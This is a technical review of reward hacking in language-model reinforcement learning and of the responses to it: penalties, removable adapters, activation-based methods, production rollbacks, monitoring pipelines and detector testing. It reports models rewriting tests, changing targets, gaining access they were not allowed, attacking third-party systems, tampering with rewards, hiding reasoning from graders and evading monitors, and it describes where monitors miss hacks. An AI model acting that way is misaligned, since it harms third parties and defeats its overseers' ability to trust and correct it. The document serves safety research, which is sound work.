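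GRAFT often performs somewhat worse than a penalty. Useful skills can end up in the forget adapter and be lost when it is removed, and if the policy starts hacking in every rollout, it has no legitimate successes to learn from. The method also fails if what the forget adapter learns from visible hacks doesn't carry over to hidden ones. Without the extra training of the retain adapter, performance in two of the toy environments fell almost to zero.

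The monitors in the reinforcement learning tests were simple rules, not language models, and every task took a single turn. Ward and colleagues applied a related method to a 32-billion-parameter model on longer coding tasks, but they trained it to imitate fixed examples instead of using reinforcement learning. The trained model never hacked when a prompt told it to, while the untrained model hacked on roughly 30% of tasks. Without such a prompt, most of the methods tested led to hacking on fewer than about 5% of tasks, so GRAFT had no clear advantage. Each method also had only one training run.

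### Acting on internal representations

*From Rebound to Remedy* bases its penalty on a direction in the policy's activations. The researchers wrote 80 pairs of ordinary sentences, with one sentence in each pair about pursuing a goal honestly and the other about taking a shortcut. They set 20 pairs aside for checking and averaged the difference in activations across the other 60 to get a "shortcut" direction. Although none of the sentences was about code, this direction separated hacks from other rollouts with an AUROC of 0.97.

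During training, the program measures how far each rollout points in this direction and compares it with the others in its group. If a rollout is z standard deviations above the average, its reward becomes:

reward × (1 − α × σ(z))

Rollouts below the average keep their reward. Because σ rises from 0.5 towards 1 as z increases, a flagged rollout keeps at most half of its reward at α = 1. At α = 2, it keeps none, and the reward for a clear hack becomes negative. For example, the full reward of 3.5 becomes −1.6 when z is 1. This probably explains why Phi-4-mini's hacking rate was 84.0% at α = 1 and 24.9% at α = 2.

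After training with write access to the tests, the results were:

| Response | Phi-4-mini: hacking | Phi-4-mini: problems solved | Llama 3B: hacking | Llama 3B: problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Removing the direction while generating | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Subtracting a fixed multiple of z | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
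| Multiplying the reward, α = 2 | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

The multiplied reward worked best, but a penalty from Claude 4.5 Haiku with a very general prompt worked almost as well. The multiplied reward also reduced hacking in two Qwen models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to 18.1% and 16.0% instead of more than 75%.

The method compares rollouts within a group, so some will always be above average, even if none is a hack. This did almost no harm in training without write access, where Phi-4-mini solved 15.0% of problems instead of 15.2%.

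Anyone reproducing the method should check where it reads the activations. According to the paper, it reads them at the last token of the prompt, but those activations are the same for every rollout in a group, so all of them would get the same score. The experiments presumably used a token from the rollout.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* (2026) describes a method that penalises the policy when its token predictions for the prompt drift from those of a reference model, but leaves the response free to change. The method needs no monitor or shortcut direction. On three tasks, hacking stayed below 3%, compared with up to 100% in ordinary training, and accuracy was as good or better. The researchers suggest this works because a policy learns to hack partly by changing how it represents the task.

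### Whether to train against a monitor

Researchers disagree about whether a monitor's verdict should affect the reward. The case for it is that penalties often work. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, compared several responses to hacking on Qwen3-4B in two environments. In one, the model could overwrite the tests for its code. In the other, it held medical conversations and earned part of its reward for flattering the user.

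Researchers penalised detected hacks, gave them negative rewards, or used *inoculation prompting*, which adds an instruction inviting the hack during training and removes that instruction afterwards. With the best interventions, models performed as well as those trained without a loophole, with no significant increase in hacking. However, results varied between runs, and imperfect monitors caused difficulties.

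The argument against penalizing the hacks a monitor flags is that training then favors the hacks it misses. Ward and colleagues cite earlier work in which policies trained against model judges learned hacks too subtle for the judges to catch. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tests monitors in three environments, including one for writing biographies, because researchers still know little about how to use monitors in training without encouraging evasion.

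The experiments disagree less than they seem to. Jiang and colleagues trained their monitor on thousands of shortcuts by the same model, including both kinds available during reinforcement learning. Ward and colleagues deliberately gave theirs a permanent blind spot and chose environments in which penalties lead to hidden hacks. They didn't measure how often this happens in practice. A penalty is therefore reasonable when the monitor covers the hacks the policy can discover, but developers rarely know in advance whether it does.

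A second monitor that never affects the reward offers some protection, because the policy has no direct incentive to evade it. HACKTRACE was this second monitor in the runs with the text-based detector. Ward and colleagues suggest that a developer with several monitors can also use some for penalties and others to decide which adapter learns.

### What to try first

No experiment has compared all of these responses on the same tasks, so the following order rests partly on judgement.

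1. **Close the loophole and remove tasks that can't be solved honestly.** Write access to the tests accounted for nearly all of the hacking in *From Rebound to Remedy*, and removing it carries no risk of teaching the policy to evade a monitor.
2. **Leave flagged rollouts out while preparing the repair.** This is easy to do and doesn't punish honest work, but the toy environments show that it fails as a lasting solution when the monitor has blind spots.
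3. **Penalise the hacks that remain, strongly enough to make them unprofitable.** For code, HACKTRACE supports a weight of at least 2 when passing earns 1. Before raising it further, a developer should measure how much the monitor takes from honest passes. For open-ended answers, evolving penalties fit better, though the evidence comes from one paper and two tasks.
4. **Move to removable adapters or inoculation prompting if hidden hacks grow.** GRAFT did better than a penalty in exactly this situation, but it needs changes to the training program and may cost some performance.
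5. **Try the representation-based methods where no reliable monitor exists.** Penalising drift on the prompt is the simpler of the two to add, because it needs no examples of hacking. The shortcut direction left more hacking behind, and both methods need independent tests on larger models.

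## Environment reviews, rollbacks and freezes in production runs

Researchers can easily close a loophole they planted themselves, but a company that trains on a large, changing collection of environments first has to find the faulty ones. By then the policy may already have learned from them, and the company has to decide how much of the run to discard. Public information about these decisions comes almost entirely from the companies' own accounts, the fullest of which is from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

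### The February rollback

In February 2026, Anthropic was running reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it later gave only to a limited set of partners. After seeing signs of reward hacking, it discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post of August 31, describes two behaviours that prompted the rollback:

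- The model wrote notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some environments did mention a reviewer in the prompt, but the model had started writing these notes on tasks that mentioned none.
- The model kept gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty by piling disclaimers and caveats onto its work.

The notes show why removing a bad environment can come too late. The model had learned the habit in environments where it made some sense and then carried it over to other tasks, so deleting those environments wouldn't have removed it from the weights. The caveats look more like the planted biases in CHERRL. Honest answers often admit a weakness, so a grader that rewards admissions may also reward empty admissions.

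Anthropic also changed the environments so that the model wouldn't learn the same behaviours again. Anthropic doesn't say what it changed, how common the notes had become, how it chose the checkpoint, or whether either behaviour came back. The account is good evidence that a rollback is practical in a large production run, but it includes no measurements of how well this one worked.

A rollback only requires a detector to show roughly when the behaviour began, whereas a penalty requires an accurate score for every rollout. But a rollback also discards everything useful that the policy learned over the same three days.

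### What the monitoring found during the run

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes an automated review of several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of training. Tools built on Claude Opus 4.6 summarised the transcripts in stages and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Researchers read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

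In the most serious finding, the model occasionally got around the network restrictions in its training environment and downloaded data that gave it a shortcut through the task. It tried to do this in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%.

In about 0.2% of episodes, the model responded to an obstacle by gaining access it wasn't supposed to have. For example, it reached a command line from a restricted graphical interface or recovered information deliberately hidden from it. It sometimes did this even when instructed not to. The review also found a few cases of looping output, which began after the model had completed its task.

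Someone who reads episodes only occasionally would probably miss rare behaviour. Reading 100 random episodes gives an 18% chance of seeing at least one case of a behaviour that occurs in 0.2% of episodes, and a 5% chance if it occurs in 0.05%. A rare hack can still strongly affect the update if it produces the only pass in its group.

Reading more transcripts wouldn't catch everything. In a small number of training episodes, Anthropic found evidence in the activations that the model was reasoning about how a grader would score its work, although its written reasoning showed no sign of this. In one case, the hidden reasoning was about how to disguise certain actions from the grader.

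In a separate risk assessment from April 2026, Anthropic tested a key part of its monitoring on a set of realistic reward hacks. The monitor detected about 90% of them often enough that Anthropic would have rated them a severe issue in a real run. It did not reliably detect these:

- The model completed only the part of the task that the grader would check, or looked for tasks that offered easy points.
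- The model stated a wrong answer so confidently that a model grader accepted it.
- The model tried to exploit a tool in an unsupported way, and the monitor recorded this as inefficient tool use.
- An inoculation prompt had described the hack as permissible, so the monitor did not flag it.

The first two can leave a transcript that looks like ordinary work. An environment review is more likely to catch them, because the reviewer can compare the task's requirements with what the grader checks.

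### The backlog and the April freeze

Anthropic did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to hack rewards until late in training, and it began building tools to monitor hacking with that model. At first it had a handful of classifiers. By the spring of 2026, an automated system reviewed every environment before and during training runs, looking for reward hacks and for prompts that didn't match their rewards. Anthropic says it found and fixed many faults this way, but it hasn't measured what share of faults the system catches.

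Anthropic reported that it was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and that a person had to decide what to do about each one the automated review flagged. Suppose a team adds 100 environments a week, the review flags 12, and people can resolve eight. The queue grows by four a week, and a more sensitive detector would only make it grow faster. If flagged environments stay in the training mix while they wait, the policy trains on more faulty tasks every week.

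In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, which gave reviewers a stable set to work through. During the freeze, it rebuilt the software that runs the environments and wrote a specification that every reward and environment must now meet. It asked the people responsible for each environment to test and fix it. It also rebuilt the review process, and every repaired environment had to pass certification again before entering another training run.

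During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix and reinstated them only after fixing them. The faults included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Anthropic doesn't say how many environments had each kind, so the share that a policy could exploit may be well below 10%, though broken tasks can also encourage hacking, as EvilGenie's ambiguous problems did. The flagged environments' share of training may also differ from their share of the mix, because some environments supply far more rollouts than others.

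Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which kept faulty environments in training longer than necessary. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to work more closely with environment owners to make its detectors more precise. Both changes are probably needed, because reviewers get used to dismissing flags when many are false, and stricter rules alone would make the backlog worse.

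### Training on the chain of thought by accident

Another reason for the freeze was Anthropic's discovery that some runs had trained on the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before giving an answer. A monitor can read this reasoning without affecting it, as long as the monitor's verdict is not used in the reward. But if a grader marks down a rollout because the reasoning includes "I'll copy the expected output", the update makes that sentence less likely, and the policy can learn to leave it out while still copying the output.

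Anthropic disclosed in its April risk assessment that a technical error had let reward code see the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes came from graphical computer use, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic is uncertain how this affected the final Mythos Preview model, but considers it plausible that the model became somewhat better at reasoning without writing its thoughts down, or at keeping secrets.

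Anthropic traced the leak to several misconfigurations in its environment software. It addressed the problem with the rebuilt software, the new specification, and technical measures that make this kind of accident less likely.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Anthropic's processes in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. A separate error had already exposed the reasoning to graders in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. Graders could also see Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether it wanted to avoid this. Redwood argues that the Opus 4.6 error should have led Anthropic to rework its development process. It guesses that many groups were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them.

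Redwood Research proposes two inexpensive checks. One is to read 100 random examples of the exact text that the grader receives. At a rate of 8%, the chance that all 100 examples would be clean is only about 0.02%. At 0.01%, however, the same audit would have just a 1% chance of finding an affected episode. The other check scales better:

1. Take random rollouts and change the chain of thought, leaving everything else as it was.
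2. Score both versions with the same grader.
3. If the rewards differ by more than the grader's ordinary variation, the grader is using the chain of thought.

Redwood estimates that someone could have noticed the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 within a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build. Both estimates are an outsider's guesses, though the arithmetic supports the first. Redwood acknowledges that Anthropic's safety case relied little on the chain of thought, so the company may have been more careful with the parts it did rely on.

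OpenAI made the same kind of mistake. It built a system to detect training on the chain of thought, scanned its earlier runs, and found that model graders had seen the reasoning of several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of rollouts. OpenAI concluded that the damage was probably small because seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards the graders gave, and because a measure of how well monitors could use the models' reasoning stayed fairly constant.

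OpenAI shared a draft of its findings before publication, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with them. But the review points out effects that the evidence can't rule out. For example, the model might mention a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and the grader might lower the reward only in those. Since 1.5% of all rollouts were affected, this would be 15 rollouts in a million (the review mistakenly gives a figure ten times higher). The average reward would hardly change, but over a very large run the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal. Redwood Research roughly estimates a 3% probability that the training suppressed something of this kind.

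Redwood also notes that companies sometimes train new models on text written by older ones. A fault in one model's reasoning could then pass to its successors, even if the later runs never expose the chain of thought to a grader.

### Training a model on 80 hackable environments

Anthropic deliberately trained a model on faulty environments to find out what a run with many missed hacks might produce. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers gave a model of the same class as Claude Opus large-scale reinforcement learning on 80 real production environments. For each environment, either monitoring had caught a model hacking it in at least one earlier run, or reviewers had found that it was hackable. The researchers call the resulting model Hacker-Opus.

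They tested it in simulated cybersecurity tasks, in which another language model made up the result of every tool call, so no real system was at risk. They ran the same simulations on the model as it was before this training, and on several of Anthropic's public models. Three of the simulations resembled real incidents from the summer of 2026:

- The prompt said that the model had access to the real internet but could attack only the targets in the exercise. Hacker-Opus attacked a third party's systems even after describing them as real.
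- In a scenario based on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, Hacker-Opus attacked its package manager, stole credentials and moved through the computing cluster. It then tried to fetch the answer key through Hugging Face and to take control of the grader.
- Notes from an earlier agent said that it had considered uploading a malicious dataset to Hugging Face but had stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus attacked Hugging Face anyway, after confirming that the site appeared to be real.

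In other tests, Hacker-Opus tampered with its own reward function, gave bioweapons advice to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to evade safety monitoring so that it could cheat. Its chain of thought expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score. The model it started from never carried out an unauthorised attack. Anthropic claims only that none of the public models misbehaved to the same degree as Hacker-Opus.

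Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in tests with no clear grader, or with no harmful action that would earn a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation, sabotage of research, or attempts to earn reward beyond the current task.

But a prompt can change those limits. A commentary on the experiment in the blog Astral Codex Ten notes that Hacker-Opus refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but that the researchers could get it to misbehave in such cases by telling it that its answer would be graded and making a grader visible. A deployed model may often work under similar conditions, because many coding tasks come with tests.

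In an earlier Anthropic study, models that learned to hack production coding environments in 2025 went on to misbehave outside those tasks, according to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* by Golechha, Black and Bloom. The studies used different models and environments, so it isn't clear why Hacker-Opus's behaviour stayed closer to graded tasks.

The experiment is strong evidence that learning hacks in real production environments can lead a model to take actions much more harmful than the hacks themselves. The researchers also found it very hard to recognise Hacker-Opus as misaligned from ordinary behavioural tests, so it is more important to catch hacks during training. Anthropic has since acknowledged that its pre-release audits did not reveal the severe misalignment in its summer incidents.

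It is much harder to say how often this would happen in ordinary training. Qi and colleagues consider their setup a plausible proxy for a run without Anthropic's safeguards, but even a careless developer would probably have many sound environments, in which honest work earns the reward. The experiment doesn't establish what share of tasks must be hackable before severe misbehaviour appears. Runs with 1%, 5% and 20% hackable tasks would give better evidence.

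The comparison models don't isolate the effect of hacking either. The starting model hadn't received the additional reinforcement learning, and the public models had different training. A copy of the starting model trained for just as long on repaired versions of the same 80 environments would be a better comparison.

Qi and colleagues conclude that reward hacking is a plausible risk factor behind the recent incidents. Anthropic goes further, saying that its investment in monitoring during the spring is a major reason its production models are unlikely to behave this way. That may be true, but it is the company's judgement of its own work, and these comparisons can't separate the effect of monitoring from that of other differences between the models.

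### Monitoring and pausing a run in progress

OpenAI's accounts focus on stopping dangerous activity quickly. In July 2026, the company paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after seeing failures that its existing tests didn't cover. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says OpenAI built new tests from those failures and began monitoring whole trajectories before restoring limited access.

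After the attack on Hugging Face, it extended its monitoring to more training runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes a system with several stages:

1. Classifiers inspect the model's activations at every token it generates.
2. When they detect a possible problem, they pass it to automated investigators, which use progressively more compute. The investigators examine the model's tool actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events.
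3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces concerning activity.
4. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Under this rule, an unresolved alarm stops the activity. This helps guard against the problem Anthropic had with reviewers dismissing flags too readily, although someone can still make the wrong decision within the half hour.

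The two limits together allow up to an hour between detection and a pause. A run that updates the policy every ten minutes could make six updates in that time, so a developer may still need to restore an earlier checkpoint even after pausing within the limits.

The system looks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. A hack like Mythos Preview's excessive caveats involves none of these and might never trigger an alert, so a developer would still need to monitor separately for reward hacking.

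OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model. Its earlier monitoring didn't cover every such run. OpenAI estimates the overhead at about 20% of the inference compute being monitored. That overhead is substantial, and OpenAI gives no detection or false-alarm rates to help judge the benefit.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened these systems. On August 18, its largest planned run was still on hold. For Astra, the upcoming model that had prompted some of these measures, OpenAI also began monitoring every trajectory in full, including the chain of thought, and added an alignment evaluation that comes before wider internal use.

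Anthropic took similar steps after disclosing on July 30 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. For several weeks, it paused higher-risk training environments for pre-release models. For evaluations, it built a classifier that can block an action before the tool call runs, end the task and alert a person. It then adapted the classifier for training so that the policy would have no incentive to evade it.

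The adaptation matters because a stopped task usually earns no reward. In training, the original classifier would therefore penalise the attempts it caught, with the usual risk of favouring those it missed. Anthropic doesn't say how it solved this.

### A procedure for review and rollback

The companies' accounts suggest the following procedure, though neither company has published it in this form and some of the details are suggestions.

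1. Review each environment before training on it. Confirm that an honest solution exists and earns the reward, and that the prompt asks for what the grader measures. Run an existing model on the task and read the attempts that pass. Inspect the exact text the grader receives, and use Redwood's test to check whether the chain of thought affects the score.
2. Certify a specific version of the environment. Any later change to its prompt, tools or grader should require a new certificate. Anyone who dismisses a flag should record the reason, and a second person should recheck a sample of dismissals.
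3. Monitor rollouts throughout the run and keep separate figures for each environment. Keep the monitor's reading of the chain of thought out of the reward.
4. Stop as much of the work as the problem requires. If a hack occurs in one environment, removing that environment may be enough. If the behaviour has spread to unrelated tasks, pause the run. If new faults arrive faster than people can review them, freeze all additions.
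5. Choose a checkpoint from before the policy learned the behaviour.
6. Repair the environments that taught it.
7. Resume, and keep measuring the old behaviour.

A team can easily roll back too few steps, because a hack usually begins long before anyone notices it. Under the formula for how a rewarded feature spreads, the odds that a rollout contains the hack grow by a constant factor at each step. If those odds double every 50 steps and the team notices the hack when it appears in 10% of rollouts, going back 100 steps would still leave it in about 2.7%. Reducing it to 0.1% would mean going back about 340 steps, so the team needs to keep checkpoints from at least that far back.

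The team can search saved rollouts for the feature to get a first estimate of when it began, then sample new rollouts from the candidate checkpoint on both affected and unrelated tasks. If 1,000 rollouts contain no hacks, the true rate is probably below 0.3%. An occasional hack needn't rule out a checkpoint, because the behaviour may have been present at a low rate from the start, and a repaired grader will no longer reward it.

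Anthropic says that when it detects a reward hack, it fixes the faulty reward or environment instead of training the policy against the monitor that found the hack. It compares possible fixes on a small, fixed evaluation that recreates the problem, and keeps its monitors and audits for a final test. Any new training data comes from a source separate from both. This makes it less likely that a fix merely teaches the policy to pass the test.

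Some repairs need new environments. In early internal use, Mythos Preview showed problems such as escalating its own privileges and making destructive attempts to clean up. Anthropic then added environments that penalised these behaviours. Some began with the mistake already made, so that the model would learn to admit it and avoid making things worse. The new environments did not reward completing the task, because that might have encouraged the model to do the same things less visibly.

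Before resuming, the team also has to discard any unused rollouts from the later policy. If the team saved text from the discarded part of the run to train other models, it should remove that text too, or the behaviour could return through the data.

Labs can resume paused environments in stages. At the end of August, Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning but was keeping some high-risk environments paused until someone could review them by hand. OpenAI checked its paused workloads one by one and tested its safeguards on smaller runs before starting the largest ones.

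## How to test whether the safeguards work

Anthropic and OpenAI publish too few error rates for another developer to copy their safeguards with confidence. A team that adopts a loop detector, a monitor or a penalty has to measure how well the safeguard works on the team's own tasks and how much it harms legitimate work.

### Replaying saved rollouts through a loop detector

A rule that stops loops is easy to test because it ends a rollout without changing the earlier tokens. A developer can generate rollouts without the rule, run the detector over them from the first token, and see exactly where the rule would have stopped each one. This doesn't work for a repetition penalty, which changes the tokens the model samples.

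Token matching and compression need only the saved text, but a rule like MiniMax's also needs each token's probability. The program should save these probabilities during generation, since the training software may calculate slightly different ones.

The test has five steps:

1. Collect a few hundred rollouts that reached the output limit, and mark by hand where each loop begins, if there is one. Include loops that change a number or alternate between two wordings.
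2. Run the detector over them. Record the share of loops it stops and how many tokens each loop runs before the stop.
3. Run it over rollouts that finished normally and passed the grader. Every one that it would have stopped is a false cut.
4. Do the same with output that ought to repeat, such as long tables, logs, JSON records, and files that the policy copies out again with a few lines changed.
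5. Add up the tokens that the rule would have saved.

If the detector cuts off none of 3,000 passing rollouts, its true rate of false cuts is probably below 0.1%. But an average over all tasks can hide a serious problem in one type of task. If 2% of the tasks involve copying files and the detector cuts off 5% of the passing rollouts on those tasks, the overall rate is still only 0.1%.

The number of tokens saved depends on how common loops are. Suppose 30 of 1,000 rollouts loop until they reach a limit of 40,000 tokens, while the other 970 average 8,000 tokens. If the rule stops the loops at 11,000 tokens on average, the total falls by about 10%, from 8.96 million tokens to 8.09 million.

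It is worth recording the time per step as well as the tokens, because the savings in each can be quite different. Many programs wait for every rollout to finish before updating the policy, so stopping the loops shortens the step a lot if no other rollout runs past 15,000 tokens, but barely shortens it if one genuine solution needs 38,000.

### Comparing runs with and without the rule

To see how training with the rule changes the policy, which replay can't show, a developer needs matched runs with the same starting checkpoint, prompts, settings and random seeds. One run has no rule, one scores stopped rollouts as failures, and one masks them.

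Comparing the runs after the same number of updates shows whether the rule changes what the policy learns, and comparing them after the same amount of compute shows whether the saved tokens lead to a better model. In both cases, the main result is held-out success. The size of the gradients and the share of looping rollouts provide further evidence.

The developer should also test the final models with the detector switched off. A policy trained with masked loops may still loop as often as it did at the start, but the problem would look smaller in the training logs because the detector cut the loops short.

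Claims about stability need several runs. If training collapses in 20% of runs without the rule, five runs in a row have a 33% chance of succeeding even if the rule does nothing. Starting from a checkpoint shortly before a known collapse makes the test more sensitive.

MiniMax's reports on M1 and M2 contain no such comparison for its early-stopping rule. The MiroMind team did compare runs with and without its repetition penalty, but that tests a change to the reward, not early stopping. The case for MiniMax's rule therefore rests on the company's judgement and on the number of tokens it can save.

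### Precision when hacks are rare

Besides its recall (the share of hacks it flags) and its precision (the share of its flags that are correct), a hacking detector has a *false-positive rate*, the share of other rollouts that it flags. Precision depends on how common hacking is. If h is the share of rollouts that are hacks, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate, then:

precision = r × h / (r × h + f × (1 − h))

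Take a detector with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%, and run it on 100,000 rollouts. If 1% of them are hacks, it flags 900 of the 1,000 hacks and 1,980 of the 99,000 other rollouts. Only 31% of its flags are correct. The same detector gives very different results at other rates of hacking:

| Share of rollouts that are hacks | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
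| 0.1% | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |
| 1% | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 1,800 | 83% |
| 50% | 45,000 | 1,000 | 98% |

A test set in which half the examples are hacks would therefore make this detector look almost perfect. Precision also falls when a safeguard works. If a repair reduces hacking from 10% of rollouts to 1%, most flags become false positives, and reviewers may conclude that the detector has stopped working.

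The detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1% to reach 90% precision when 1% of rollouts are hacks. Adding a second check on the flagged rollouts is often easier than lowering the rate that far. If the second check has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent, it keeps 810 of the 900 true flags and about 40 of the 1,980 false ones, which raises precision to 95%. Two language models reading the same transcript probably share many mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

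Low precision is mainly a problem for people who review flags. At five minutes each, 2,880 flags take 240 hours. The effect on training depends more on the false-positive rate. Excluding the flagged rollouts would discard only 2% of the honest work, which is usually a small loss. False flags are more serious if they all fall on one kind of honest solution, because a penalty would teach the policy to avoid it.

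Recall is harder to measure. In the 1% example, the detector misses 100 hacks among 97,120 unflagged rollouts. Someone who reads 500 unflagged rollouts at random has a 60% chance of finding no hacks. A developer finds more hacks per hour by reading the unflagged rollouts that have large advantages or look suspicious under another method, but then has to correct for the uneven sampling when estimating recall.

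Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. In EvilGenie, the GPT-5 judge caught 10 of 12 hacks, which is consistent with a true recall between about 55% and 95%.

### Testing the detector again after training

Because a penalty favours the hacks that a detector misses, an error rate measured before training can be badly wrong afterwards.

Suppose a sample of rollouts contains 1,000 hacks, 900 of a kind the detector detects and 100 of a kind it misses. After training with a penalty, a sample of the same size contains 20 of the first kind and 200 of the second. The detector's count fell by 98%, but the true number of hacks fell by only 78%, and recall dropped from 90% to 9%.

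The text-based detector in the HACKTRACE experiments failed in this way. To notice such a failure, a production team needs a second detector whose output never affects the reward. Preferably, the second detector uses different evidence, such as activations or hidden tests.

Two detectors can also give a rough estimate of how many hacks both missed. Suppose reviewers confirm 300 hacks among the flags of detector A and 200 among those of detector B, with 60 in both groups. Detector B has found 60 of A's 300, or 20%. If it finds the same share of all hacks, there are about 1,000 in total. A has found 30% of them, and about 560 were missed by both detectors. The true number is higher if the two detectors tend to miss the same hacks.

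Teams should test the second detector on fresh labels at several checkpoints, since it can become less accurate too. It also becomes less independent each time they use it to choose a checkpoint or a repair. Teams that make many such choices need another set of labelled rollouts that they use only at the end.

### Countdown-Code

A test of any safeguard has to count honest passes as well as hacks, because a policy that submits nothing has a hack rate of zero. Counting honest passes requires an exact check of whether the policy solved the task. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a testbed with such a check and released the code.

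In each task, the policy must write an arithmetic expression that uses every given number once and equals a target. It receives a solution file and a test file, and returns edited versions of both. It can rewrite the test so that every answer passes, or change the problem. In one rollout, the policy couldn't make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, so it replaced the target with 175, which it could reach.

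The training reward checks whether the returned test file passes. A separate program checks the expression against the original numbers and target, and its result never enters the reward. A rollout that passes the first check and fails the second is a hack.

Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with GRPO. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The others improved at the puzzle even though they could have cheated.

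The results changed when the researchers fine-tuned the models on worked examples before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test file. About 1.2% of these were hacks that o4-mini wrote without being asked to cheat. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked. But during reinforcement learning, the hacking rate rose to between 80% and 90% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, while Llama-3.1-8B barely hacked.

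When the researchers removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data and repeated the same reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero and true success reached about 78%. This is strong evidence that a few bad examples caused the hacking in that model. Testing a model just before reinforcement learning can give false reassurance, because the hacking rate was close to zero at that point too.

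Hacking started earlier in all three smaller models tested when hacks made up more of their 2,000 fine-tuning examples (5%, 10% or 20%). Llama-3.2-3B ended with a hacking rate of about 80% at every share, while Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the lowest share and around 50% with the other two. Qwen2.5-3B had reached about 60% with no fine-tuning, so the clean examples may have partly protected it.

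### How hacking spread to other tasks

Khalifa and colleagues then tested three models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, without training on it. They showed the models up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. GPT-5 Nano judged whether each solution that passed the visible tests was a hack:

| Model | Before any training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
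| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | not stated | 17% |

Qwen3-8B was at 3% after fine-tuning, so most of its increase came during reinforcement learning. On harder problems from LeetCode, the three models ended between 10% and 14%.

A safeguard needs testing on tasks and exploits that were not used in training, because the form of the hack can change between tasks. On the number puzzle, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, while on HumanEval the models wrote the expected answers into their programs. A detector that looks only for edited test files would have missed the hard-coded answers.

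These percentages count hacks among solutions that passed the visible tests, so a model can't get a low percentage just by failing everything. But the percentage can rise when legitimate passes become rarer, even if the number of hacks stays the same. Also publishing hacks as a share of all attempts would make it easy to tell whether a rise came from more hacks or fewer legitimate passes.

The judge adds some uncertainty. The researchers compared it with human labels using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

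κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For one model on LeetCode, the judge and the human annotators agreed 96% of the time, but κ was only 0.60. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced 90% agreement, presumably because hacks were rare. Several of the HumanEval figures are inconsistent, however. With yes-or-no labels, 75% agreement can't give a κ above about 0.53, yet the paper lists 0.70 for one model. Either the annotators used more than two categories or the table contains errors.

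### Hacks prevented and honest work lost

Khalifa and colleagues tried several responses to hacking on the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All of them kept hacking below 20%, but their effects on true success differed greatly:

| Response | True success on the puzzle |
|---|---|
| Strict instruction not to change the tests | Fell to zero |
| Milder instruction | Settled near 40% |
| Inoculation prompting | Fell early in training, then partly recovered |
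| Penalty for detected hacks | Recovered and kept improving |
| Removing hacks from the fine-tuning data | Reached about 78% |

Judged by the hacking rate alone, the strict instruction would have looked like a success.

The penalty subtracted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from a reward of 1, and larger penalties worked better. Even with the largest penalty, a detected hack still earned 0.25, more than an honest failure. In a group with no honest pass, a hack would still have a positive advantage, which may explain why some hacking remained. Larger penalties also reduced hacking on tasks outside training, from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode.

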